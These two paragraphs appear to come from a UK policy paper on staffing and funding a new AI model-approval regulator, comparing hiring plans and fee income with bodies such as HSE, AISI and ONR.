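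Hiring 60 people in the first year is ambitious. HSE took ten months to fill 82 offshore posts, mostly from within government. The AI regulator would probably need to take some staff from AISI, which would weaken AISI unless the government replaced them. If hiring fell behind, the regulator should delay the date on which approval becomes compulsory rather than assess the first models with too few people.

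This mix would also keep income fairly stable in a year with few submissions. If developers submitted 10 models in the third year instead of 20, income would fall by £5 million, compared with about £20 million under hourly charges alone. A reserve of £10 million, or three months' costs, would cover a £5 million shortfall for two years. ONR, which has little freedom to build up reserves, ended March 2026 with £7.8 million in cash, enough to cover less than four weeks' costs.
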